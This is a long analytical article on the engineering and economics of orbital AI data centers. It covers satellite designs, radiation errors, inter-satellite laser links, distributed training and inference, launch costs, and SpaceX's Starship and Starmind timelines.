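A conventional satellite has separate panels, computer and radiators, and needs wiring, plumbing and supports to connect them. Gaalema and colleagues propose combining all three in one panel, 1.7 meters on a side. Thin solar cells cover the front, and the back is a vapor chamber, a flat heat pipe that spreads heat over the whole surface. A small computer between them uses one kilowatt. The satellite would have over 16,000 of these panels, rolled around a central hub for launch. Inflatable tubes would then unroll them into a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long. The satellite would weigh about 150 tons, provide 16 megawatts and fit in one Starship.

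The back of a solar panel is about the right size to cool a computer powered by the front. Each square meter of cells supplies about 367 watts to the chips, and the same area at 35 °C can radiate that much plus some extra heat from the cells and from Earth. The chips would stay near 41 °C, and the authors calculate that they would use about a quarter less energy per token (the unit of text that a language model processes) than chips cooled by a radiator at 60 °C. They extrapolated these efficiency figures from Nvidia's published data, and nobody has measured them.

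The design would reach 112 kilowatts per ton, or about 9 kilograms per kilowatt, which would meet Musk's target. But it assumes that someone will develop nearly every component, including the solar cells and the chips. The authors also expect continuous sunlight at 1,000 kilometers, well below the 1,600 that Bargatin and colleagues give as the minimum for it. Turyshev's formula gives eclipses of up to about 13 minutes at that altitude, for a month or two each year. Running all 16 megawatts through an eclipse would take 23 to 46 tons of batteries. Switching the chips off instead could be worse, because the water in the vapor chambers could freeze. The panels weigh only about three kilograms per square meter, so with no heat coming in they would cool from 35 °C to freezing in roughly six minutes. A higher orbit would avoid the eclipses but expose the hardware to more radiation.

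Bargatin and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania propose a data center with a lighter structure. It is a vertical chain of small computers, a few kilometers long for two megawatts and tens of kilometers long for 20 megawatts. Gravity pulls harder on the lower end, while the upper end tends to swing outward, so the chain stays taut by itself. A cable under tension can be much lighter than a beam that has to resist buckling. Tethers of up to 31.7 kilometers have flown in low Earth orbit, but none carried thousands of computers.

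Each computer has two solar discs, three meters across, set in a shallow V. If the pair turns away from the Sun, the pressure of sunlight pushes it back. The team simulated a 0.1-gram dust grain hitting the edge of a disc at 11 kilometers per second. In a chain of 1,001 computers, the twisting settled to about 0.05 degrees within two hours. Three parallel tethers join the computers so that one impact is unlikely to cut the chain.

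One computer and its panels weigh about 10 kilograms and produce two kilowatts of solar power, which works out to 5 kilograms per kilowatt. This looks optimistic. The solar discs weigh two kilograms and the radiator five, which leaves about three for the processors, the pumps and a 20-millimeter shield of water and aluminum. Water that deep weighs 20 kilograms per square meter, so a three-kilogram shield would cover only a very small box. The estimate also leaves out the engines at the ends of the chain.

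The table compares all of these estimates. The first three rows are goals or plans.

| Design | Kilograms per kilowatt | Kind of kilowatt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's target | 10 | IT | van Berkel |
| SpaceX's goal | 7–10 | Not specified | Gaalema and colleagues |
| Starcloud's 200-kilowatt satellite | 15 | Not specified | Foust |
| Starlink V2 mini | About 20 | Solar | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |
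| Starlink V3 | 20–34 | Solar | van Berkel, Gaalema and colleagues |
| One-megawatt example | 34–59 | IT | Turyshev |
| Integrated panel | About 9 | IT | Gaalema and colleagues |
| Tethered chain | 5, without end engines | Solar | Bargatin and colleagues |

### How long the power lasts

An orbital data center needs no power grid or fuel. It also needs no water supply, because any water in its cooling system circulates in a closed loop. However, its power and cooling equipment wears out, and technicians cannot readily reach it to make repairs.

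Turyshev expects panels to end their mission with 75% to 95% of their original output and batteries with 70% to 90% of their capacity. Radiators can also fail suddenly when a speck of debris punctures them and the coolant leaks out. The expected number of punctures grows in proportion to the area. If a 100-square-meter radiator had a 10% chance of a puncture during its life, a 2,500-square-meter radiator would have a 93% chance of at least one. Designers can divide a radiator into many sealed sections so that each puncture disables only a small part, but the extra valves and pipes add weight.

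Broken chips are a similar problem. On the ground, technicians replace failed chips by hand, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that the simplest solution in orbit is to launch spares. A robot could in principle swap parts, but *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* counts the extra mass needed to make a satellite's parts replaceable. The panels also have to keep facing the Sun. Most satellites do this with spinning wheels and thrusters, so a satellite that loses control of its direction can lose power even if its panels still work. The tethered design is unusual in using sunlight for much of this pointing.

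These limits reduce performance more than they set a fixed end date. If panels lost 15% of their output every five years, they would still produce about 72% after ten years and 52% after 20, enough to run some of the chips if the rest of the satellite survived. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit might not need its batteries for most of the year. AMSAT-OSCAR 7, an amateur radio satellite launched in 1974, stopped transmitting in 1981 when its batteries failed. In 2002 it began transmitting again, powered directly by its panels whenever they were in sunlight.

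## Radiation, links between satellites, and which AI work fits in orbit

An orbital data center is useful only while its chips compute correctly, even if its panels last ten years. Radiation wears chips out and corrupts the data in them. Many AI jobs are also too big for one satellite, so satellites have to share results over laser links that carry far less data than the cables inside a data center on the ground. These limits make it very hard to train a large model in orbit but matter much less for running a trained one.

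### Radiation damage and errors

Satellite builders can buy chips hardened against radiation, but these are expensive and several generations behind the best commercial ones, as van Berkel points out. Companies planning AI satellites therefore intend to fly ordinary data-center chips behind metal shielding.

Radiation slowly builds up electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, which can eventually make the chip fail. Engineers measure the cumulative dose in rads, a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram of material. A single fast particle can also cause an immediate error by leaving a trail of charge that flips a stored bit or spoils a calculation. If no check catches it, the program continues with a wrong number, which engineers call a silent error.

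Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested a Trillium, one of Google's TPUs, and its host server in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. They expect a chip behind 10 millimeters of aluminum to absorb about 150 rad a year in Google's planned orbit, or 750 rad in five years. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the expected five-year dose. The other parts kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose in the test, and the team saw no permanent failure from accumulated dose.

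Errors from single particles may be the bigger problem. The chip made a silent error about once per 17 rad, or nine times a year in orbit. At one request per second, this would spoil about one answer in three million, which the team considers probably acceptable. Memory errors that the hardware detected but could not repair occurred about once per 44 rad, or three to four times per chip per year, and each one halted the test.

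At these rates, errors would be frequent in a large fleet. If Nvidia's GPUs were as sensitive to radiation as the TPU, a satellite with 72 of them would make a silent error every 14 hours. A fleet of 8,000 such satellites would make one every six seconds, and a memory error would stop a chip every 16 seconds. When many chips train one model in step, a stopped chip can hold up all the others, and a silent error can spread to every copy of the model. Operators regularly save the state of a training run and return to the last save after a failure, but a run that stopped every 16 seconds would hardly advance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave the effect on training for further study.

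The beam test used only protons, while satellites are also hit by heavier cosmic-ray nuclei, and it delivered in a short time the radiation a satellite would receive over years. The expected dose also depends on the shielding. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so designers will want to use less. Turyshev estimates a dose of about 5,000 rad over five years behind a few millimeters of aluminum in a similar orbit. At that rate, the memory would reach its 2,000-rad threshold after two years. At 1,200 kilometers, he estimates 12,000 to 20,000 rad. A satellite high enough to avoid eclipses all year would therefore need much heavier shielding.

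### Laser links and close formations

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that satellites training a model together would need links of about 10 terabits per second to perform roughly as well as a data center on the ground. The lasers on Starlink satellites carry about 100 gigabits per second, a hundredth of that, over distances of up to 5,400 kilometers.

Starlink's links are slow partly because they are long. A laser beam spreads to at least 190 meters wide after 5,000 kilometers. A 10-centimeter telescope at the far end catches at most 1.6 millionths of a watt from a five-watt laser, and a weaker signal can carry fewer bits per second. Fast data center transceivers need about 240 millionths of a watt to receive 24 channels, each in a slightly different color of infrared light.

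Halving the distance between satellites quadruples the light that arrives. Within about 300 kilometers, there would be enough light for all 24 channels, which together carry 9.6 terabits per second. At much shorter range, the beams stay so narrow that several would fit side by side in the space of one telescope, with room for four at 1.25 kilometers and 16 at 320 meters.

Google's example formation has 81 satellites within one kilometer of a central one, all in the same orbital plane. Each follows a slightly different ellipse but takes the same time to orbit Earth. If Earth were a perfect sphere and nothing else disturbed the satellites, they would repeat the same arrangement every orbit without using their thrusters, and the distance between neighbors would vary between about 100 and 200 meters. Earth's equatorial bulge distorts the pattern, but a small change to the ellipses would cut the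 drift to less than three meters per second per year for each kilometer from the center, a modest amount for thrusters to correct.

This formation exists only in simulation. In a laboratory, the team used off-the-shelf parts to send 800 gigabits per second each way across a short gap between two devices that were not moving relative to each other. The total, 1.6 terabits per second, is a sixth of the planned capacity. A test in orbit must wait for Google's linked pair of satellites in 2027.

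### Training across 8,000 satellites

Van Berkel compares a one-gigawatt data center of 8,000 racks with 8,000 satellites, counting each satellite as one rack. He estimates how much data could pass between the two halves of each network. On the ground, where each rack has 72 fast links into a shared system of switches, the total is 28,800 terabytes per second. In orbit, he assumes that each satellite has Starlink-speed links to its nearest neighbors only. If the satellites formed a flat grid, few links would connect the two halves, and the total would be 2.25 terabytes per second. If they formed a cube, it would be 10 terabytes per second.

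The cut matters because of how companies train large models. Van Berkel uses the example of a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

1. Each rack holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text, typically about a million tokens in all. This takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10¹⁸ for the batch. Running at half their peak speed, 8,000 racks would finish in three milliseconds.
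2. Each rack now has its own proposed correction to every parameter. The racks average these corrections so that all the copies stay identical, an operation called all-reduce. At 12 bytes per parameter, about 12 terabytes cross the middle of the network.
3. The racks start the next batch, and repeat the cycle for months.

The times in the table are 12 terabytes divided by each network's capacity. The last column compares the slower step in each row, computing or averaging, with the three milliseconds a batch takes on the ground.

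| Network | Capacity across the middle | Time to average | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 racks on the ground | 28,800 TB/s | 0.4 ms | Full speed |
| Flat grid, 100 Gb/s links | 2.25 TB/s | 5.3 s | 1,800 times slower |
| Cube, 100 Gb/s links | 10 TB/s | 1.2 s | 400 times slower |
| Flat grid, 10 Tb/s links | 225 TB/s | 53 ms | 18 times slower |
| Cube, 10 Tb/s links | 1,000 TB/s | 12 ms | 4 times slower |

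With Starlink-speed links, the cube of 8,000 satellites would train the model about as fast as 20 racks on the ground. The 10-terabit links Google has in mind would close most of the gap. But Van Berkel adds that the usual way of averaging on such a grid sends the data across the middle more than once. Larger satellites would make the bottleneck worse, because fewer satellites would have fewer links across the middle. The fleet would also have to keep 32,000 to 48,000 laser beams on target. At Google's spacing, a flat formation of 8,000 satellites would have a radius of about 10 kilometers.

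He concludes that cost-effective training of the largest models in orbit is "not credible" within two to three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic.

This result depends heavily on batch size. A million tokens spread over 8,000 racks gives each rack 125, about a paragraph of text, before it has to stop and average. With a batch ten times larger, the racks would do ten times as much computing for the same amount of communication, and the cube with 10-terabit links could roughly keep pace with training on the ground. Van Berkel uses a million tokens because training stops converging well if the batch gets too large. He also considers new training methods, but sees "no obvious alternatives to all-reduce".

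### Training with less communication

Researchers at Google have been developing DiLoCo, a training method that does all-reduce much less often. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the total change. If the learners share every 100 steps, they send a hundredth as much data. A later version sends the model in pieces at different times to spread out the traffic.

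The newest version, in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also lets learners train without waiting for one another. A central program collects changes from the learners that are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back a merged model. A learner that breaks down can rejoin later.

The team trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of two to five gigabits per second. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this took 236 times less bandwidth than synchronized training and produced a model of the same quality. The same reduction would cut the disadvantage of van Berkel's cube with Starlink-speed links from 400 times to less than two. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governing such methods, cites experiments in which DiLoCo-style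 training beat ordinary training in certain settings and worked better as models grew. It also calls the method well suited to unstable connections.

Separate learners would help with radiation errors too. The Google team simulated training runs in which each chip stopped about once a year. With 2.4 million chips, ordinary training did useful work only 18% of the time, or 40% if the run could continue without the broken chips. Splitting the same chips into 16 learners raised the figure to 86%. At the error rates in the beam test, memory errors would interrupt the 8,000-satellite fleet about two million times a year, close to the number in this simulation. The comparison is rough because the simulated fleet had four times as many chips and each failure took away a smaller share of them.

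Nobody has trained a frontier model this way in orbit, or published results for a fleet like van Berkel's. His model is about 80 times larger than the one Google trained across four regions. The simulations stopped at 16 learners, so they are weak evidence about 8,000 satellites that each act as a learner. A learner in orbit would more likely be a whole formation like Google's. If each satellite provided 100 kilowatts, 16 formations of 81 satellites would have about 130 megawatts. Van Berkel estimates that frontier training uses tens of megawatts, growing 2.2 times a year.

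Satellites in each formation would still need fast links. Li and colleagues object that training software assumes a constant, lossless network, while links in orbit come and go as satellites move. This is a serious problem for scattered satellites but a smaller one for a close formation, where neighbors stay in view of each other. Van Berkel's doubts about the next two or three years look justified, since no pair of satellites has yet demonstrated a link anywhere near fast enough. His doubts about the next ten years are less convincing, because he assumes that training will keep needing so much communication.

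### Running finished models

A satellite that holds a whole model can answer requests without exchanging data with other satellites. Van Berkel finds that how fast it answers depends mainly on the memory next to the chips, which is the same in orbit as on the ground. He calls this use of orbital computing promising, provided that each satellite works alone.

Companies have already run small models in orbit. According to *SpaceMoE* (2026), the Chinese company Guoxing Aerospace reported running a language model in orbit in September 2024, more than a year before Starcloud's first launch. Tests in orbit remain scarce, and *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the shortage as an obstacle.

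If a model is too large for one satellite, or has too many users, several satellites could share the work. Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*, calculated how far apart these satellites could be. One satellite could process the user's prompt and send its intermediate results to another, which would generate the answer. For a 32,000-token prompt to Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, these results total 12.6 gigabytes. Sending them takes about a second at 100 gigabits per second, or an eighth of a second at 800. The transfer happens only once per request, so moving the satellites 1,000 kilometers apart adds three milliseconds.

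Engineers can also split each layer of a model between two satellites, so that one relates the words to each other and the other does the rest of the layer's computing. The satellites must then exchange data twice per layer for every token. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, so if the satellites were 100 kilometers apart, the travel time of light alone would add 63 milliseconds per token and limit the model to 16 tokens per second. To generate 100 tokens per second while spending a tenth of the time on communication, the satellites would have to stay within one to three kilometers of each other, as they would in Google's formation. Troch and colleagues modeled only the communication and left power, heat and radiation for later work.

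Users on Earth would notice little delay. For someone directly below the orbit, a signal takes about five milliseconds to go up and back. People near local noon or midnight are farthest from a dawn-dusk orbit, and for them the round trip could take about 80 milliseconds through relay satellites or 150 through cables on the ground. Delay matters more for an AI agent that uses tools on Earth, because 100 tool calls made one after another at those longer delays would add 8 to 15 seconds.

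### Data exchanged with the ground

Turyshev divides orbital computing into three classes. He expects the best early results from sorting satellite data in orbit, which already has paying customers. Computing on communications satellites also looks favorable, since the communications business already pays for the antennas and operations. General computing for people on Earth, which includes nearly all the AI work that SpaceX and Starcloud want to do, gains little from being in space. It has to compete on cost with data centers on the ground, and its data has to fit through the link between the satellite and Earth.

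He measures this last constraint by how much data a job exchanges with the ground for each joule of energy its chips use:

maximum bits per joule = average rate of the ground link ÷ power in use

In his example, a satellite has one 200-gigabit laser and is in view of a ground station 20% of the time. The chance of a clear sky over at least one of the four stations is 94%. Pointing, signal fades and other overheads leave 70% of the remaining capacity, for an average rate of 26 gigabits per second. A 100-kilowatt satellite that is busy 80% of the time could exchange up to 328,000 bits per joule, or 148 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. A ten-megawatt satellite with the same laser could exchange only 1.5 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, so larger satellites need more links.

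Turyshev concludes that services closely tied to users or stored data on Earth are a poor fit for orbit. Still, the satellite's average link to the ground seems to have ample capacity for text. If a token takes four bytes, the link could carry about 800 million tokens per second, far more than one rack can generate. A job that constantly reads large files on Earth is more likely to be limited by the link. Each rack in van Berkel's ground network can exchange up to 7.2 terabytes per second with the others, about 2,000 times the link's average rate.

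Training could fit under the limit if the operator sent the text up in advance. The average link would move about 280 terabytes a day, or 70 trillion tokens at four bytes each. The links between satellites limit training much more than the link to the ground does.

### How large a model one satellite could run

Van Berkel estimates that a handful of 120-kilowatt racks could run eight copies of a trillion-parameter model, each handling 64 requests at a time. If a handful means five, each copy needs about 75 kilowatts. A satellite that delivered 100 kilowatts to its chips could run one copy, with some power to spare. If instead its panels produced 100 kilowatts when new, only about 60 would reach the chips under Turyshev's assumptions, and the model would have to run more slowly.

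This is a rough estimate that could easily be off by a factor of two. Memory determines whether a model fits, while power mainly affects how fast it runs. Van Berkel treats fitting such a model on one satellite as a near-term goal that depends on more efficient chips.

The gap between training and running a model is much larger than this uncertainty. A 50-megawatt training run would occupy 500 satellites of 100 kilowatts for months, all linked closely enough to share their results. After training, each satellite could run its own copy of the model. The operator could also train the model on the ground and send it up. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would be a one-terabyte file and take about five minutes to send at the average speed of Turyshev's link.

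## Cost, and the dates people give

A satellite that can run a large model still has to compete with servers on the ground, which have no launch costs. Companies will launch a few satellites as experiments whatever they cost, but they will launch thousands only if customers can afford the computing, or if some customer cares more about getting it quickly than about the price.

### The price that orbit has to beat

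Turyshev reduces the comparison to one condition. Orbit can compete with the ground when

(launch cost per kg + build cost per kg) × mass per kW + link cost + operating cost ≤ ground cost per kW

Launch cost includes getting the satellite to its working orbit, which may be higher than the one where the rocket releases it. Build cost covers materials, assembly, testing and a share of the engineering. Both are in dollars per kilogram, so multiplying their sum by the mass per kilowatt of IT power gives dollars per kilowatt. Link cost is the satellite's share of the telescopes, antennas and terminals that connect it to Earth. Operating cost includes insurance and disposal, expressed as a lump sum. Turyshev compares these costs with what a company pays on the ground for the building, electrical equipment and cooling, which he puts at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. He leaves out the chips because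 both sites need them.

Dividing the ground cost by the mass per kilowatt gives the most a company could spend on building and launching each kilogram if link and operating costs were zero. The table shows this limit for Musk's target of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, Starcloud's planned 15, the 40 in Turyshev's example, and the 49 he gets for a group of satellites.

| Mass per kilowatt | Ground cost $10,000/kW | Ground cost $20,000/kW | Ground cost $40,000/kW |
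|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | $1,000/kg | $2,000/kg | $4,000/kg |
| 15 kg | $670/kg | $1,330/kg | $2,670/kg |
| 40 kg | $250/kg | $500/kg | $1,000/kg |
| 49 kg | $200/kg | $410/kg | $820/kg |

The public price of a Falcon 9 launch is about $3,400 per kilogram, which is 3.4 to 13.5 times the allowance in the 40-kilogram row and doesn't include building the satellite. Live in the Future gives the list price of a whole rocket as $74 million. A Falcon 9 meets the condition only in the top right corner of the table, where it would leave $600 per kilogram for building the satellite. Reducing the mass per kilowatt from 40 to 10 kilograms helps as much as cutting launch and construction costs per kilogram by three quarters.

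The next table gives the launch bill for one gigawatt of IT power.

| Mass per kilowatt | Mass of one gigawatt | At $3,400/kg | At $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 10,000 tons | $34 billion | $2 billion |
| 40 kg | 40,000 tons | $136 billion | $8 billion |

Using Musk's mass and a launch price of $200 per kilogram, Van Berkel also gets $2 billion, which he calls modest compared with the $35 billion to $60 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data center on the ground. But he counts only the launch, and $12 billion to $20 billion of the ground cost is computing hardware that a company would also need in orbit. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a $200 launch price would leave between $50 and $800 per kilogram to build the satellite. A two-ton car that sells for $40,000 costs $20 per kilogram, so the target is not absurd for a mass-produced machine, but a satellite is much harder to make than a car.

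### Links, failures and electricity

At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, every $1,000 per kilowatt of link and operating costs lowers the allowance by another $25 per kilogram. Turyshev assumes that an optical ground site costs $5 million to $50 million. Four sites serving a single one-megawatt satellite would therefore cost at least $20,000 per kilowatt, twice the low estimate for the whole ground facility. A large fleet could share the sites and pass data between satellites, greatly reducing the cost per kilowatt. An operator could also buy capacity on someone else's relay network. In Turyshev's example of a data-heavy job, buying relay capacity is cheaper than building ground stations at $10,000 per kilowatt only if it costs less than about one cent per gigabyte.

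Early satellite failures raise the cost of computing. If 10% of the surviving satellites fail each year, a five-year mission costs 27% more per unit of computing than one with no failures. At a 20% failure rate, it costs 58% more. Turyshev's condition omits the chips, but they matter here because they are lost when a satellite loses its thrusters or power. At van Berkel's hardware prices, launching 27% more chips would cost $3,200 to $5,400 per kilowatt, or $80 to $135 per kilogram, which is a third to a half of the lowest allowance in the 40-kilogram row.

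The condition also compares purchase prices, although ground and orbital equipment last for different lengths of time. A building and its substation can serve several generations of chips, while a satellite's panels and radiators burn up along with its chips after about five years. The ground operator also pays for electricity, which van Berkel estimates at $600 million a year for a gigawatt, but avoiding that bill in orbit does not make up for replacing the power plant every five years. If the building lasts 15 years, the ground site costs $19,000 to $49,000 per kilowatt including electricity, and the orbital operator has to buy three satellites in succession. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the allowance is about $160 to $410 per kilogram, before counting interest, links or failures.

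### Google's learning curve

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035. Many manufactured products get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern that economists call a learning curve. Solar panels have followed one of about 20% for over 40 years. The Google team finds a similar rate for SpaceX, whose price fell from at least $30,000 per kilogram on its first rocket, Falcon 1, to about $1,800 on Falcon Heavy. By then the company had launched around 400 tons in total. The argument continues from there:

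1. Going from $1,800 to $200 is a ninefold drop, which takes just under ten doublings at 20% each.
2. Doubling 400 tons that many times gives about 370,000 tons.
3. A Starship that carries 200 tons would need about 1,800 flights to launch this much, or 180 a year for ten years.

If SpaceX launched only 104,000 tons, the same curve would give about $300 per kilogram.

The tonnage SpaceX would need to reach $200 is very sensitive to the learning rate. The team found rates between 18% and 24%, depending on which prices and starting points it chose. At 24%, SpaceX would need about 100,000 tons, and at 18% about 860,000.

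Recent launch prices are well above what a 20% curve predicts. SpaceX says it has launched about 7,400 tons since 2023, according to Fortune (2026), and a curve starting from Falcon Heavy would put the price at about $700 per kilogram by now. A Falcon 9 launch costs about five times that. SpaceX's own costs may have followed the curve more closely. The team cites estimates that the company's profit margin is as high as 75%, which would mean a cost of $900 per kilogram at the $3,600 price the team uses for Falcon 9. SpaceX could then launch its own satellites for far less than it charges Starcloud, which needs a competitor to Falcon 9 and Starship before it can expect the savings.

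The team also estimated Starship's cost from its planned size, engines and fuel. Launches would cost SpaceX about $460 per kilogram if it threw the rocket away after each flight, $60 if it used every part ten times and $15 if it used every part 100 times. Fuel alone costs about $8. With ten uses and a 75% margin, customers would pay less than $250. This route to cheap launches depends on reusing the rocket at least ten times, and the learning curve depends on flying very often, so both need a great deal of cargo. The Google team thinks such growth is unlikely unless companies other than SpaceX build large constellations. It suggests AI computing as one source of demand, so orbital data centers may have to help create the demand that makes their own launches cheap.

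A launch price of $200 would not by itself make orbit as cheap as the ground. The team reaches that threshold by comparing the cost of launching a Starlink V2 mini, spread over five years, with what American data centers pay for power. Launch comes to $810 a year per kilowatt, and ground power to $570 to $3,000. But electricity bills on the ground help to pay for the power plant, while the orbital figure covers launching the solar panels but not making them. The orbital figure is also per kilowatt of solar power, and with Turyshev's losses it rises to nearly $1,400 per kilowatt at the chips. The comparison assumes that every satellite lasts five years, and it leaves out the chips and buildings. The team says this is not a full economic analysis, and the $200 threshold is best understood as the price at which launch stops being the main obstacle.

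### Starship's record

Starship is a two-stage rocket. The first stage, a booster called Super Heavy, lifts the upper stage and then returns to the launch site. SpaceX hopes to catch both stages with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again soon after.

By mid-November 2026, SpaceX had flown Starship 15 times since 2023, but only the last two flights had gone into orbit, according to Mediafax's *Imagini incredibile. O navă uriașă a revenit pe Pământ* (2026). The first orbital flight, on September 28, ended with a splashdown in the Pacific. On November 14, the tower caught an upper stage after 14 orbits, SpaceX's first attempt at such a catch. The day before, the booster had veered offshore during its return and blown itself up, as designed, and SpaceX was still looking for the cause, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15*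 (2026). SpaceX has caught and reflown older boosters but has not yet reflown one of the current version, according to UA.News' *Starship launches 26 Starlink V3 satellites into orbit*.

The catch matters for cost because SpaceX has always thrown away the upper stage on Falcon 9. But the company has only shown that it can recover an upper stage. The cost estimates above depend on how much work the stage needs between flights, especially on its heat shield, and nobody will know that until SpaceX has flown the same one several times.

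Starship has also carried much less than the forecasts assume. The 26 Starlink V3 satellites released on the November flight weighed about 52 tons, at van Berkel's estimate of two tons each. SpaceX designed the rocket to deliver 100 tons, according to *The SpaceX IPO filing has arrived* (2026), and the Google team's calculation uses 200. SpaceX may have kept the load light for a test, so the rocket may be able to carry more. If 52 tons were the limit, launching Google's 370,000 tons would take about 7,100 flights instead of 1,800.

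Nobody outside SpaceX knows what a Starship flight costs. The company spent $3 billion developing the rocket in 2025 and $930 million in the first quarter of 2026, but its filing for a public share offering gives no verified cost per kilogram, according to New Space Economy. SpaceX told investors in May that Starship would start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, and it did.

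### What people have predicted

Musk has made the boldest forecast. At Davos in January 2026 he called AI in space a "no-brainer" that was two to three years away, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. When he announced SpaceX's merger with xAI the next month, he wrote that within two to three years "the lowest-cost way to generate AI compute will be in space". Van Berkel quotes this passage but dates it to October 2025.

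SpaceX was more careful when it wrote to investors. In the draft filing that Reuters saw in April, the company warned that its orbital AI plans involved "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability". The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), which carried the report, explains that American law requires companies to list such risks and that doing so also protects them from lawsuits. The warning is therefore weak evidence that SpaceX's managers expect to fail, but better evidence that they could not give investors Musk's date as a fact. In the version published in May, SpaceX expected to start deploying the satellites "as early as 2028", according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*. By November it was aiming for 2027.

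| Speaker and date | Claim | What the date refers to | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, February 2026 | Space will be the cheapest place for AI computing in two to three years | Cheaper than the ground | Runs SpaceX, which was about to sell shares |
| SpaceX, April 2026 (draft filing) | Orbital AI "may not achieve commercial viability" | No date | Must disclose risks, and gains legal protection by doing so |
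| SpaceX, May 2026 (public filing) | Deployment "as early as 2028" | First satellites | Selling shares |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2025 | Launch at $200/kg by about 2035, if Starship flies about 180 times a year | Launch price only | Work on Google's satellite project |
| Johnston, Starcloud | Ten gigawatts for Crusoe from the early 2030s | Several gigawatts | Raises money for and sells orbital computing |
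| Bezos, Blue Origin | Data centers of a gigawatt or more in ten or more years | First gigawatt | Owns a rocket company with its own constellation plans |
| Van Berkel, July 2026 | Cost-effective training of the largest models is not credible in two to three years, and ten looks optimistic | Cheaper than the ground, training only | University researcher who also consults for Snap |
| Amazon, 2026 | SpaceX may be unable to deploy the whole constellation | Full constellation | Runs a rival satellite network and sells computing on the ground |

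People who give dates are often answering different questions. Musk is talking about price and Bezos about size, so they disagree less than the number of years suggests. Musk's date is still the hardest to defend. For orbit to be cheapest by early 2029, SpaceX would need to reuse Starship routinely and build satellites that weigh close to 10 kilograms per kilowatt and cost a few hundred dollars per kilogram, all within about two years of its first catch. It has not done any of these yet.

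In the same announcement, Musk described launching a million tons of satellites a year, which would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing annually. That is over 400 times the roughly 2,300 tons a year SpaceX has averaged since 2023. It would take 27 flights a day at 100 tons each, close to his goal of 30. Van Berkel notes that forecasts of worldwide data center construction for AI in 2030 are well below 100 gigawatts, so even if SpaceX could launch that much, it might not find enough customers.

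The first gigawatt needs far less, about 100 to 400 flights of 100 tons at 10 to 40 kilograms per kilowatt. Falcon 9 needed about ten years to reach its hundredth flight. If SpaceX flew Starship ten times in 2027 and doubled the number every year, it would pass 100 flights in total in 2030 and 400 in 2032. Many of those flights will carry internet satellites, or fuel for NASA's Moon landings. A first gigawatt in the early to mid-2030s seems possible for SpaceX if its satellites are light, and somewhat later if they are heavy. Bezos's "ten or more years" fits the estimate for heavy satellites.

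Orbit could become cheaper than the ground for some customers before it does for most. The best case is a company that wants to run trained models, cannot get a grid connection for years, and would otherwise pay near the top of Turyshev's range. Google's analysis suggests that launch alone will stay too expensive until the mid-2030s for anyone who pays SpaceX's prices. SpaceX pays only its own costs, so launch could become cheap enough for it several years earlier.

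### 100,000 satellites by 2035

We can test SpaceX's plans against one of the deadlines in its licence, which requires the company to have 100,000 Starmind satellites working by November 25, 2035, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). At 200 kilowatts each, they would total 20 gigawatts.

If the satellites last five years, any that SpaceX launches before late 2030 will have worn out by the deadline. So it would have to launch all 100,000 in the final five years, or 20,000 a year. The Starlink network has just over 11,000 satellites. The table shows how many launches this would take, counting each satellite's 200 kilowatts as IT power.

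| Mass per kilowatt | Mass of each satellite | Tons a year | Flights a year at 100 tons | Flights a year at 52 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 2 tons | 40,000 | 400 | 770 |
| 15 kg | 3 tons | 60,000 | 600 | 1,150 |
| 40 kg | 8 tons | 160,000 | 1,600 | 3,080 |

SpaceX launched Falcon 9 rockets 165 times in 2025, after 15 years of flying them. The lightest case needs 17 times the mass that SpaceX now launches in a year, and the heaviest needs 70 times. In the doubling scenario above, SpaceX would fly Starship 2,000 times between 2031 and late 2034, enough to launch the lightest satellites if every flight carried them. By late 2034 it would be launching three or four times a day. Few industries double their output seven years in a row, and a single grounding after an accident could delay SpaceX by months.

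SpaceX could make the task easier by launching smaller satellites, since the deadline sets a number of satellites, not kilowatts. It could also make them last longer than five years, though their chips would be out of date. Without either change, SpaceX looks unlikely to have 100,000 working satellites by 2035. Amazon has doubts about the whole constellation, and the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* reports that rivals have called SpaceX's effort a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". Amazon competes with SpaceX, but the arithmetic supports its doubts about the full million satellites.

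Starmind could miss its target by a wide margin and still be large. By the estimates Turyshev uses, American data centers are adding 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts of average load a year. A tenth of that would meet Forethought's test of a meaningful share, at least within the United States. Launching that tenth would take 34 to 92 Starship flights a year at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, or about 140 to 370 at 40 kilograms per kilowatt. SpaceX already flies Falcon 9 more often than the low end of that range, and it would not be surprising if Starship reached the low end by the mid-2030s.

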